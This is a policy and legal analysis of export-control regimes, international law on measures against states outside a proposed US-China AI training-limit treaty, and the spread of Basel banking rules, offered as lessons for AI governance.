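The Wassenaar Arrangement still works on less contentious items. In December 2025 its members revised the entries on lasers, cameras and seabed surveying equipment, and removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance, according to the group's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They scheduled their next meeting for December 2026, the group's 30th anniversary. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* finds that nobody made a serious effort to dismantle any of the groups in 2025, even though states were increasingly acting alone or through other frameworks.

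Membership has stayed at 42 since India joined in December 2017. Montenegro says it meets all the conditions for joining, but a document from its government accuses Russia of obstructing new members, as The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) reports.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Nuclear Suppliers Group included both superpowers from its first meeting. They were rivals, but neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. After India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 using Canadian and American technology, the United States invited six other suppliers to London: the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses British archives to show that the State Department kept the group small to improve its chances of success.

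France, an American ally, was the main obstacle to stricter nuclear export rules in the 1970s. The United States, Britain and Canada wanted suppliers to sell only to countries that let international inspectors into all their nuclear facilities, including those that used no imported equipment. British officials believed that four of the seven suppliers supported this and that two more would follow if France did. France, then outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, refused. The group had 15 members by 1978, when it published weaker guidelines. It held no full meeting for 14 years, although the Soviet Union and some other members had wanted to keep meeting.

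Pakistan's nuclear programme advanced during that gap. As early as 1976 Britain suspected that Pakistan was buying inverters, electrical devices that have many industrial uses but can also run uranium-enrichment centrifuges. Inverters were not on the group's list. Britain asked other manufacturing countries one by one to stop selling them, and the resulting controls were slow and uneven. Britain did not approach the Soviet Union, partly because officials feared that Moscow would exploit the information politically. Members can thus be reluctant to share intelligence with a group that includes a rival.

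The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme revived the group in 1991. In 1992, as France joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members made full inspection a condition of supply and adopted a list of dual-use goods.

The group now has 48 members, including China, which joined in 2004. An account that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) published in May lists what members should consider when a government applies. The applicant should:

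- be able to supply the listed goods, or have them pass through its territory;
- follow the group's guidelines;
- have export controls in its national law;
- belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty or an equivalent agreement, and comply with it;
- support international efforts against weapons of mass destruction.

Members weigh these five factors but decide by consensus, so an applicant that satisfies all five can still be rejected.

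The group has kept its lists up to date better than the Wassenaar Arrangement has. A three-year review that ended in 2013 produced 54 agreed amendments, and members approved further changes after their meetings in 2023, 2024 and 2025 (Tropepi, *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, 2026). This record leaves out proposals that failed, and the war in Ukraine has strained this group too. But Russia has less reason to obstruct it than to obstruct Wassenaar, because nuclear controls mostly restrict sales to countries without nuclear weapons, whereas new Wassenaar entries can make it harder for Russia to buy technology for its own armed forces.

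### India's exemption and its blocked application

The 1992 rule stopped most nuclear sales to India, which would not open its weapons facilities to inspectors. In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group agreed by consensus to an exception that let members sell India nuclear goods for civilian facilities under inspection. India had promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, accept inspection of the civilian ones and continue its moratorium on testing. China, already a member, could have blocked the decision but did not.

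India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a week later. At the group's Seoul meeting that June, China led the opposition to India, arguing that members first needed a common rule for applicants outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some other governments shared its doubts. India's application is still blocked. In June 2026 Slovakia reaffirmed only a "constructive approach" to it, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

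The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rejection of India and Pakistan to their absence from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their absence is a serious objection, because the treaty's 1967 cut-off would require India to join as a non-nuclear state. But it has not always been decisive, since France took part in the group for 17 years before joining the treaty. China's rivalry with India and close ties with Pakistan probably explain part of its position on their membership. The order of entry also matters, because India could veto Pakistan if it joined first.

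The exemption gave India much of the trade it wanted but no vote. It also used up most of the group's leverage over India, which kept its weapons. If members of an AI agreement sell chips to a non-member for inspected data centres, they should therefore renew that access one year at a time. They should also make access depend on limits at all the state's large sites, because India's exemption left its military facilities outside inspection.

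### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 without the Soviet Union or China. Russia joined in 1995. China promised several times in the 1990s to follow the regime's main guidelines, published its own missile export controls in 2002 and applied for membership in 2004. The members turned it down that year, largely because the United States and others believed that Chinese companies were still selling missile technology to countries such as Iran and Pakistan.

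The Missile Technology Control Regime's refusal to admit China protected the group's standards and kept China from gaining a veto. It also left a major missile producer outside the group's meetings and free to decide which guidelines to follow. It is hard to say whether membership would have changed China's exports, because members enforce the rules themselves. After joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, China sold Pakistan more reactors, on the disputed ground that an earlier agreement covered them.

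India applied to join the missile regime in 2015. Italy reportedly held up its entry during a dispute over two Italian marines whom India accused of killing fishermen. India became a member on 27 June 2016, three days after the Nuclear Suppliers Group's Seoul meeting ended without admitting it. It later joined the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons. China belongs to none of these three groups, so it could not block India's entry. But treaty status also mattered less in them, so India's admission to them does not prove that China alone has kept it out of the nuclear group. India can now veto any new Chinese application to the missile regime.

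| Group | Founders | Size now | Entry rule | Rivals inside at the start? | Ability to update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM | United States and Western European allies, 1949–50 | Closed in 1994 with 17 members | Existing members' consent | No | Its targets had no veto, but allies often disagreed |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 33 states, 1996 | 42 | Consensus | Russia yes, China no | Minor changes continue, but Russia has blocked several additions since 2022 |
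| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Seven suppliers, 1975 | 48 | Consensus, after weighing published factors | Soviet Union yes, China no | Inactive from 1978 to 1991, but amended its lists after each meeting from 2023 to 2025 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | G7, 1987 | 35 | Consensus | No | Small updates continue, with strain since 2022 |

### What this means for the United States and China

These four groups suggest that a group's purpose matters more than whether rivals belong to it, though four cases are too few to establish a rule and the groups differ in much besides membership. COCOM existed to deny technology to the Soviet bloc, so it could not admit Russia without abandoning that purpose. Its members closed it and replaced it with a looser arrangement. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, could include the Soviet Union because both superpowers wanted to restrain third countries.

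American chip controls on China and Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies both resemble COCOM. Adding China as a member would not be enough to turn either into a joint agreement. If the United States and China founded an AI agreement, its common controls should apply to sales to countries that had not joined. The two governments could negotiate over the existing American restrictions separately, since China would block any shared list meant to hold it back.

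The nuclear precedent is encouraging for controls on third countries, but less so for a training limit. The superpowers kept their own arsenals while restricting other states' access to nuclear technology. A training limit would restrain the United States and China themselves, so each would have more reason to weaken it from inside.

Relations between members can also worsen after a group is founded. Russia helped found the Wassenaar Arrangement as a partner, and most of the other members now use export controls against it. A US-China agreement therefore needs rules that still work when its two main members are barely cooperating.

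An addition to the Wassenaar list can take three years. If a change to the treaty's training limit took as long, and the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a developer at the old limit could by then build a model that would have needed 27 times as much compute at the start. The treaty should therefore lower the limit by a set factor every year unless the United States and China both agree to suspend the reduction, so that a deadlock leaves the stricter rule in force. The inspectorate could adjust the factor within a range fixed in advance, such as between two and five, as it learned how fast training methods were improving. Washington and Beijing might accept this more easily than an open-ended power to change the limit, because each would know the strictest possible outcome before signing.

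For chips, the list should describe performance instead of naming products, so that it covers new processors as soon as they go on sale. Technology that the description misses could be controlled provisionally for a year while members discuss it. A committee of technical experts like the Nuclear Suppliers Group's would not be enough, because that committee only makes recommendations and governments still decide by consensus.

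An AI agreement should also state explicitly that members may adopt stricter national controls than the common list requires, as some states did when they went beyond the Wassenaar list. It should also copy the nuclear group's practice, in which a member that refuses to sell a dual-use item notifies the others, and they consult it before approving a similar sale. This would make it harder for a buyer to play one supplier against another, as China could with machine tools in the 1990s, though it would not restore the veto that members had under COCOM.

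Intelligence about smuggling or secret projects needs a more private channel. Britain's caution over Pakistan suggests that governments will hold back evidence if they must show it to a rival. They could instead give it to a small unit in the inspectorate, which would investigate without revealing the source. But each superpower would worry that the other had agents in that unit, so both would probably still withhold their most sensitive evidence.

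Finally, the treaty should allow members to suspend another member without its consent. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe did this in 1992, when it suspended Yugoslavia under a rule that excluded the accused state's vote. Members could use the same rule against a smaller member that resold chips. Suspending the United States or China would in practice end the training limit, so the treaty should instead specify which obligations either country may stop observing, and for how long, if the other commits a serious breach.

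## What members may lawfully do to states that stay out

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. The United States has not ratified the convention but accepts this rule as customary law, which is unwritten law based on what states do and believe they must do.

An outsider's consent to a duty is harder to establish than its consent to a right. Under Article 35, an outsider takes on a duty only if the parties intended to create one and the outsider expressly accepts it in writing. Under Article 36, the parties can grant a right to one outsider, a group or all states, and an outsider is presumed to agree unless it indicates otherwise. A state that uses the right must meet the conditions attached to it. Members could therefore offer every non-party the right to buy advanced chips on condition that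 it admits inspectors, and a state that declined would take on no duty.

### Custom and treaties said to bind everyone

Article 38 recognises that a treaty rule can become customary law and then bind states that never joined. The International Court of Justice set the test in 1969 in the North Sea Continental Shelf cases. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed along a line equidistant from the coasts, as a 1958 convention provided. West Germany had signed but not ratified that convention, and the court held by 11 votes to 6 that the rule did not bind it.

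For a treaty rule to become custom, it must be capable of serving as a general rule of law. State practice must be extensive and virtually uniform, and must include the states that the rule specially affects. States must also follow the rule because they believe the law requires it. A rule can become custom quickly. The court gave little weight to boundaries drawn by parties to the convention, since they may simply have been applying it.

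A numerical limit on AI training would probably fail this test. A number that members lower every year is hard to treat as a general rule, and a state about to build frontier AI would be specially affected. That state could also object from the start, which generally exempts a state from a new custom. In 1996 the same court found no customary ban on all use of nuclear weapons because, although nobody had used one in war for half a century, states disagreed about whether the law was the reason.

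Members could make a more promising argument from an older customary duty, which requires each state to take reasonable care to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm to other states. They could argue that their safety standards show what reasonable care requires, even of non-members. But courts have applied this duty mainly to physical and environmental harm, and a breach is hard to prove before any harm has occurred.

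Some lawyers argue that certain treaties create a status that all states must respect. In 1856 Russia agreed with Britain and France not to fortify the Åland Islands in the Baltic. A League of Nations commission of jurists concluded in 1920 that any state holding the islands, including newly independent Finland, had to respect this. The drafters of the Vienna Convention considered a separate article on such treaties but left it out. The best examples concern particular places, such as islands and canals, so they give little support for a worldwide limit on what states may do in their own data centres.

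### Binding Security Council resolutions

The UN Security Council can bind all UN members without their individual consent. In April 2004 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to deny support to non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass laws against such activities and control related materials and exports.

India and Pakistan were among the governments that objected to the Security Council acting as a world legislature. The council has only 15 members, and five of them can veto any resolution, including one that would bind them. Pakistan, then on the council, voted for the resolution after negotiations but kept its reservations about the council legislating in this way.

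A similar resolution on AI could require every state to stop private developers from exceeding the training limit. This would cover most frontier developers, since they are companies. However, Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as one acting without a state's lawful authority. If an AI resolution copied that definition, a government could exempt its companies by licensing them. The text should therefore cover all developers, whether or not a government has authorised them.

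If the United States and China founded the agreement, two of the five Security Council vetoes would no longer be an obstacle. To pass a binding resolution, the two countries would still need nine votes in all and no veto from Russia, France or Britain. The resolution would override conflicting treaties, because Article 103 of the UN Charter gives Charter obligations priority.

### Conditions on access

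The *1995 Fish Stocks Agreement* puts pressure on outsiders by restricting their access to fish. It covers stocks that migrate through the high seas or between the high seas and national waters. Regional organisations set catch limits for these stocks. Under Article 8(4), only states that join the relevant organisation or agree to apply its rules may fish the stocks it manages. Article 8(3) requires the organisation to admit states with a real interest in the fishery, on terms that do not discriminate against them.

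Under Article 17, a state that neither joins the regional organisation nor applies its rules must not authorise its ships to fish those stocks. Article 21 also lets members of the organisation board and inspect the ships of states outside it. Both articles bind outsiders only if they have joined the worldwide agreement. By joining, those states consented in advance to rules that a smaller group would make.

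An AI agreement could use the same two layers. States that joined only its reporting part could promise not to let their developers exceed the limit set by members of the stricter part. They would have no vote on the limit but would have accepted it in writing. This promise should be optional, because some governments would otherwise refuse to join even the reporting part.

Restricting access to chips is legally simpler in one respect than restricting access to high-seas fish, which nobody owns. Members' companies make the chips, and no general rule of customary law obliges them to sell. The main limits on such restrictions come from trade treaties.

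### Refusing chips

Suppose state H, a WTO member outside the agreement, hosts a company that plans to train a system above the limit. The mildest response by the agreement's members would be to stop selling chips to H. GATT, which is part of WTO law, generally prohibits export bans. It also requires a WTO member to extend any advantage it gives one country to all other WTO members. A chip ban aimed only at non-parties would breach both rules unless an exception covered it.

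The general exceptions in Article XX allow measures necessary to protect human life or health, which is the most natural defence for a safety agreement. But members must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same situation. In 2014 China lost a case over its limits on rare earth exports, partly because it had not shown that it placed comparable restrictions on its own users. Members would face the same criticism if they cut off state H while their own developers kept training without limits. The exceptions also require evidence. *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* (Zhou, 2026) reports that on 30 January 2026 a WTO panel rejected a US attempt to justify parts of the Inflation Reduction Act on grounds of public morals.

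Article XXI, the security exception, is broader. It lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in matters concerning nuclear materials, trade in arms and military supplies, and war "or other emergency in international relations". *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, by Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis, notes that the exception can justify tariffs as well as import and export bans, but that every dispute so far has concerned the emergency clause.

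| Panel ruling | Measure | Was there an emergency? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2019 | Limits on transit from Ukraine | Yes, the conflict with Ukraine | Russia won |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Measures affecting a Qatari broadcaster | Yes, the break in relations with Qatar | Won in part, because its failure to prosecute piracy had no plausible link to security |
| United States, 2022 | Tariffs on steel and aluminium | No, world overcapacity was not enough | United States lost |
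| United States, 2022 | Labelling Hong Kong goods as Chinese | No, tensions were not serious enough | United States lost |

Russia argued in the 2019 case that each government could decide for itself what its security required. Thompson Hine's *WTO Dispute Settlement Panel's Decision to Rule on National Security Exception* (2019) explains that the panel rejected this argument but still found for Russia. The panel itself decided whether an emergency existed, then gave Russia wide discretion over its response, as long as Russia acted in good faith and the measures were plausibly connected to its security.

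The Washington Examiner's *US objects to WTO ruling limiting national security justification for tariffs* quotes a US diplomat who called the ruling "unpersuasive". The article suggests that only ongoing armed conflicts would qualify for the security exception, but the panel's definition also included latent conflict and heightened tension. Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* notes that every panel to consider the question has rejected the American view that governments alone can judge whether the exception applies. In March 2026 the United States proposed that WTO panels note a security claim without reviewing it, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026).

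Members might have trouble showing an emergency if state H were a friendly country with an ambitious laboratory. They could rely instead on the clause about military supplies, since armed forces use AI chips. No panel has tested this argument, and it would be weak if the buyer were an ordinary cloud company. A Security Council resolution would be a much safer basis, because Article XXI also protects action that governments take under the UN Charter to maintain peace.

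Refusing to sell chips to states that stay out carries little practical risk, even if the legal defence is uncertain. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing, as the United States did after both of its 2022 defeats. China complained to the WTO about the first American chip controls in December 2022 but did not ask for a panel over the next two years.

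### Tariffs

A tariff on all of state H's exports would probably break the rule on equal treatment and any tariff ceilings members had promised. Members could defend it as the mildest measure strong enough to change H's behaviour. But a tax on shoes or furniture has no direct connection with AI safety, so a panel would be unlikely to consider it necessary to protect life. Taxing goods made with AI would be easier to defend but harder to enforce.

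The most useful precedent is a WTO case about shrimp imports. The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to use devices that let sea turtles escape from nets. In 1998 the WTO's appeals body ruled against the way the United States had applied the ban, because it had negotiated seriously with some countries but not others and had required them to adopt essentially its own rules. It had also excluded shrimp caught with the right devices if they came from uncertified countries.

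The United States then offered negotiations to the countries it had neglected and agreed to accept programmes that protected turtles equally well. In 2001 the appeals body upheld the revised ban. An AI agreement would be easier to defend legally if members negotiated with state H first and accepted H's own safeguards where they were equally effective, even if H refused to join.

### Financial sanctions

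Members could bar their banks from financing state H's project or freeze the developer's assets. No general rule of customary international law requires a state to keep doing business with another. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not violate the customary ban on intervention but breached the two countries' friendship treaty. Members would therefore need to check their commercial, investment and financial-services agreements with H before acting.

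Freezing the reserves of State H's central bank would be much harder to justify, because customary law gives such assets special protection. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian reserves in 2022, and they can argue that the freeze was a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that is permitted in response to another state's breach of international law. State H has breached no treaty by training a large model, so members would have to show that it had broken another obligation, such as the duty to prevent serious harm abroad.

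The main objection to financial sanctions is that if members also threatened banks in third countries that dealt with H, they would be regulating companies outside their territory. China and many developing countries also oppose sanctions that lack Security Council approval, so China, if it were a founding member, might want to limit the sanctions to the developer and its suppliers.

### Cyber operations

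Sabotage could corrupt the developer's data, delete its model or damage its equipment. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen conclude that poisoning training data in such an operation against China would probably not amount to a use of force. Physical damage could amount to one. Many lawyers think the Stuxnet attack, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, was a use of force, although no state has formally said so.

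An operation below the level of force can still be unlawful intervention if it coerces a state on a matter the state has the right to decide. Corn and Jensen believe a carefully designed operation could avoid this. But they stress the intended outcome, and sabotage meant to make state H give up frontier AI looks coercive.

Governments also disagree about whether a cyber operation can violate sovereignty without being coercive. Britain does not accept that it can, according to Lawfare, but it interprets the ban on intervention broadly. Sabotage intended to change H's AI policy could therefore be unlawful even on the British view.

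The best remaining argument is necessity, which can excuse a breach if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Unlike a countermeasure, it does not require the other state to have done anything wrong. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. But it rejected Hungary's argument that necessity justified abandoning a dam project on the Danube, because the environmental dangers were uncertain. Members would have the same difficulty, since nobody can say which training run would produce an uncontrollable system.

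### Armed force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the use or threat of force. Members could lawfully bomb state H's data centre only with H's consent, with Security Council authorisation or in self-defence against an armed attack. Many governments accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept it against a danger that might emerge years later.

Corn and Jensen think China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. The argument for attacking H is even weaker if the danger is an accident, because a system escaping its developer's control would not be an attack by H.

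Those who want to allow force reply that a state that waited for a visible attack would act too late. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that pursuing total dominance through superintelligence is itself coercive, so threatening to sabotage such a project is self-defence. They are answering Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who call such threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is about strategy, but a court would still require an armed attack before accepting a claim of self-defence.

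Israel made a similar argument about timing after it bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, claiming it had acted before the reactor could help Iraq build a bomb. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and lawyers again disputed whether self-defence could justify it.

Repeated strikes could eventually change the law if governments defended them as lawful and others agreed. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that the US administration has stopped pretending to comply with the law. If so, its strikes are poor evidence of a new legal right, because it isn't claiming one.

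Legal scholars have written little about attacks on a non-party's AI project. *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (Lubin, 2025) criticises existing law for concentrating on the start and conduct of war while neglecting the peacetime development of military technology, including AI. That is a good reason to write rules for development, but the lack of such rules does not give states a right to attack.

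Even a lawful act of self-defence would have to comply with the law on targets. The law of armed conflict applied to Iran's 2026 attacks on data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, as Just Security explains. Under that law, attackers may strike only military objectives. A commercial data centre is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A laboratory that was dangerous only because it might lose control of its system could fail to meet those conditions, and attacking it would then be unlawful.

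### How MIRI's draft treats non-parties

The draft by Scher and colleagues includes nearly every measure above. Article X encourages members to help each other monitor non-parties with satellites and other intelligence. Article XII lets members sabotage AI projects, seize chips and destroy facilities, including in non-party states. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, but they don't need the council's approval.

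Article XII applies when a state, "whether a Party or a non-Party", works towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement's other articles. Those articles do not bind a non-party, so it cannot violate them. MIRI's earlier treaty also presumes that anyone training above its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, used about four times the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, so a non-party repeating that training run could face an attack without any other evidence of its aims. But in international law, a state that claims self-defence has to prove the facts it relies on.

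Scher and colleagues base their argument on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Under their draft, members would also agree not to treat a proper protective action as aggression. That might count as advance consent to some action on members' own territory, although lawyers disagree about how far such consent can go and whether a state can withdraw it. Members cannot consent on behalf of a non-party. The draft would also leave states that had withdrawn open to attack, even though their consent would be more doubtful still.

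The precedents in the draft give limited support for acting without the Security Council. The council itself imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006 after the country tested a nuclear weapon. The United States and Britain claimed that earlier council resolutions authorised their 1998 bombing of Iraq, but other governments disputed that claim. The draft also cites Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes on Iran, but the fact that states have taken such action does not establish that it is lawful.

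Without Security Council authority, members could probably refuse to supply chips to non-parties and impose some sanctions on them. Non-destructive sabotage would be legally doubtful, and bombing a non-party for training a model would almost certainly be unlawful. Under the draft, the two-member Executive Council reviews each action, but the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

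Putting the threat in the treaty could also make the treaty's validity open to challenge. The companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that signatories should make clear in advance that they would use force, to avoid miscalculation (*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*). But if the attack would be unlawful, threatening it is unlawful too. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state's consent was obtained by an unlawful threat of force. A government that joined to avoid being bombed could later argue that it was never bound.

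### Drafting to reduce legal risk

The following clause would give members a stronger legal position towards non-parties:

> The parties shall apply the same conditions for access to advanced chips to non-parties as to each other. A non-party qualifies if it accepts inspection in writing and the Inspectorate finds that it complies with the training limit. It may end this acceptance with six months' notice, but inspection shall continue until it has returned or disabled the chips it received under these conditions. If a non-party prepares to exceed the training limit, the parties shall offer it talks and an inspection. If it refuses, they shall refer the matter to the UN Security Council within seven days. Nothing in this Agreement authorises the threat or use of force contrary to the UN Charter.

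Paragraph 1 follows the Fish Stocks Agreement and the ozone treaty's exemption for non-parties that complied with its rules. It also makes a WTO complaint harder to win, because members would be treating states differently based on their conduct rather than their membership. For the same reason, members must first enforce the limit on their own developers. A compliant non-party would otherwise get chips without paying for the inspectorate, so members should charge it the cost of its inspections.

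Paragraph 2 makes inspection a written duty that lasts as long as the chips do. Without that duty, a state could buy a large stock of chips, withdraw its acceptance and keep them without inspection.

Paragraph 4 does not change any state's right of self-defence under the UN Charter. MIRI would probably object that the paragraph weakens deterrence, but a government determined to attack might still do so. The other parties would not have endorsed the attack in advance, and hesitant states could join the treaty without appearing to approve of such attacks.

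The founders should also seek a Security Council resolution before the limit takes effect, when no particular state is the target. If they cannot get one, they could ask the WTO for a waiver. WTO members granted one in 2003 to countries in the Kimberley Process, which bans trade in rough diamonds with non-participants to keep rebel groups from selling them. A waiver formally needs the support of three-quarters of WTO members, but they normally decide by consensus, which any member can block, so the founders would have a better chance if they asked before state H had a laboratory to protect.

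## What is lost when most states have no say

The members of an AI agreement would have few lawful ways to force its rules on other states, so they would depend on many governments choosing to adopt them. Bank regulators have relied on voluntary adoption for decades. A committee that began with rich countries writes the main international banking rules, and more than 100 countries without a vote have adopted at least the earliest of them. But adopting the rules has often done little to change how banks behave.

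### How banking rules spread without votes

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a set of rich economies, founded the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision at the end of 1974, after the failure of the West German bank Herstatt disrupted currency markets. The committee's best-known rule, from 1988, requires international banks to hold capital (money that can absorb losses) worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Virtually every country with active international banks introduced this rule, now called Basel I, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*. The committee's rules are not a treaty, and countries outside the committee have no duty to follow them.

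*Financial convergence in the financial periphery* (Jones and Zeitz, 2019) reports that by the late 1990s more than 100 non-member countries had based their banking regulations on Basel I. One reason was market access. The US Federal Reserve may license a foreign bank only if the bank's home authorities supervise it thoroughly, and American and European regulators came to use the Basel rules as a yardstick. Taiwan and South Korea adopted Basel I because they feared their banks would otherwise lose foreign markets. Foreign banks entering a country also favour common rules, since following one set is cheaper than two.

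Investors add to the pressure. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (Jones, 2020) describes how Iran's central bank governor tried to reassure foreign banks by promising to adopt the newest Basel rules in January 2016, three days after economic sanctions ended. Regulators also imitate colleagues they meet in regional networks, partly because following a common standard protects them from blame if a bank later fails.

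The IMF and the World Bank encouraged all countries to adopt Basel I, and they assess how well countries supervise their banks. They gave mixed advice on Basel II, a much longer rulebook from 2004. The IMF advised Belize against it but urged French-speaking West African countries to adopt it.

Jones and Zeitz divided Basel II into ten parts and tested which links between countries predicted its adoption. In 2008, non-members had adopted about 0.6 more parts for each additional part in force, on average, in the countries where their banks operated, and about 1.1 more for each additional part adopted by other countries in their regulators' networks. Trade links did not significantly predict adoption. By 2013, after several large economies had joined the Basel Committee, neither banking links nor regulators' networks significantly predicted adoption among the countries still outside, which seemed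 to respond more to rivals competing for the same investors. These are correlations, and countries in the same network may have had other reasons to adopt the same rules.

An AI club could benefit from similar pressures. Cloud companies would probably prefer one set of rules for all their data centres, and governments that want those data centres would have a reason to adopt it.

### Adoption on paper and in practice

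A capital rule works only if banks admit their losses. Suppose a bank has $100 million of loans and $10 million of capital, a ratio of 10%. If it admits that borrowers will never repay $6 million, its capital falls to $4 million and its ratio to about 4.3%, roughly half the minimum. If the regulator lets it treat those loans as sound, its ratio stays at 10%.

In *When do governments implement voluntary codes and standards*, Walter (2004) found considerable evidence of such leniency in East Asia after the 1997–98 financial crisis. About 90% of the countries in a World Bank survey said they had adopted the 8% minimum. The table compares the capital that banks officially held in early 2002 with the financial strength ratings, from A to E, that the credit-rating agency Moody's gave them a year later.

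| Economy | Official capital ratio | Moody's rating | On the Basel Committee then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 27.4% | B | No |
| Indonesia | 19.3% | E | No |
| Hong Kong | 16.0% | C+ | No |
| Thailand | 13.1% | D− | No |
| United States | 12.4% | B | Yes |
| South Korea | 10.8% | D− | No |
| Japan | 10.5% | D− | Yes |

Indonesian banks reported more capital than American ones but got the lowest rating. The accounts of Thai Danu Bank, which belonged to the Singaporean group DBS, help to explain such gaps. Singapore's regulator required DBS to disclose how the bank would look under Singapore's accounting rules. Its bad loans would have been about five times as large as under Thai rules, and it would have been insolvent instead of solvent.

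Walter expects governments to comply only on paper when real compliance is expensive and hard for outsiders to check. Eight of the ten major East Asian economies met an IMF standard for publishing economic data, where anyone could check compliance on a website, but none had fully adopted international accounting standards, which cost companies more and are much harder to check. The IMF and the World Bank also had reasons to keep quiet, since naming weak banks could start a bank run and damage the two institutions' relations with governments. In a later book, *Governing finance*, Walter describes the result in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand as varying degrees of "mock" compliance.

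Cost and weak checking explain the results in the table better than the lack of a vote does, though seven economies are too few to settle the question. Japan helped write the Basel rules, yet its banks were rated no higher than Thailand's. Singapore and Hong Kong had no seat and set a stricter minimum of 12%. Walter's explanation is that their banks and companies had suffered less in the crisis and could afford to comply.

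The later rules also spread less widely on paper than it first appears. *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (Jones and Zeitz, 2017) examined 100 jurisdictions outside the Basel Committee. By 2015, 71 of them reported using some of Basel II, but the 100 jurisdictions used, on average, only about four of its ten parts. For Basel III, which followed the financial crisis of 2007–09, the average was about one of eight parts. Even these figures may be too high, because regulators who had adopted the rules were probably more likely to answer the survey.

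The number of governments that had copied an AI training limit into law would be a poor measure of whether the limit worked. To find out, inspectors would need to see data centres and training records. A rule that governments can follow by publishing a list of chips should spread more reliably than one that requires careful safety testing, though a government could publish a false list.

### Giving more countries a seat

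The financial crisis led the Basel Committee to expand. In March 2009 it invited Australia, Brazil, China, India, Mexico, Russia and South Korea. Three months later it invited Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey, Hong Kong and Singapore (Basel Committee, 2009). It now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions.

The new seats brought less influence than their number suggests. Jones reports that regulators from emerging economies take less part in the committee's work, and attributes this to their having fewer experts and less institutional capacity than the older members. Developed countries also dominate the committee's consultative group for talking to non-members, and the poorest countries have few places in it.

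### The states outside AI talks

In September 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI counted participation in seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles and the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Seven rich countries took part in all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) likewise describes many initiatives in which few states participate continuously.

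The number would be lower today if WAICO were counted, since its signatories include Laos, Togo and Tanzania. The original figure also makes exclusion look more harmful than it was, because most of the seven initiatives produced only non-binding principles. Being left out of an agreement that controlled access to chips would matter much more.

Leaders from the Global South have asked for access to AI as well as a say in its rules. In Paris in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that governance should ensure access for all, especially in countries short of computing power, talent and data. That April, African governments issued a declaration in Kigali proposing a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. In July, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, warned against AI becoming the privilege of a few countries. India and Brazil belong to the G20, so they were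 not among the 118, and their interests may differ from those of small states. But a club that offered outsiders only a vote on training limits would ignore much of what these governments want.

The UN has created two processes open to every region. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. In its press release, the panel warned that governments are relying on conflicting evidence and on perspectives that "do not necessarily reflect local realities" (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

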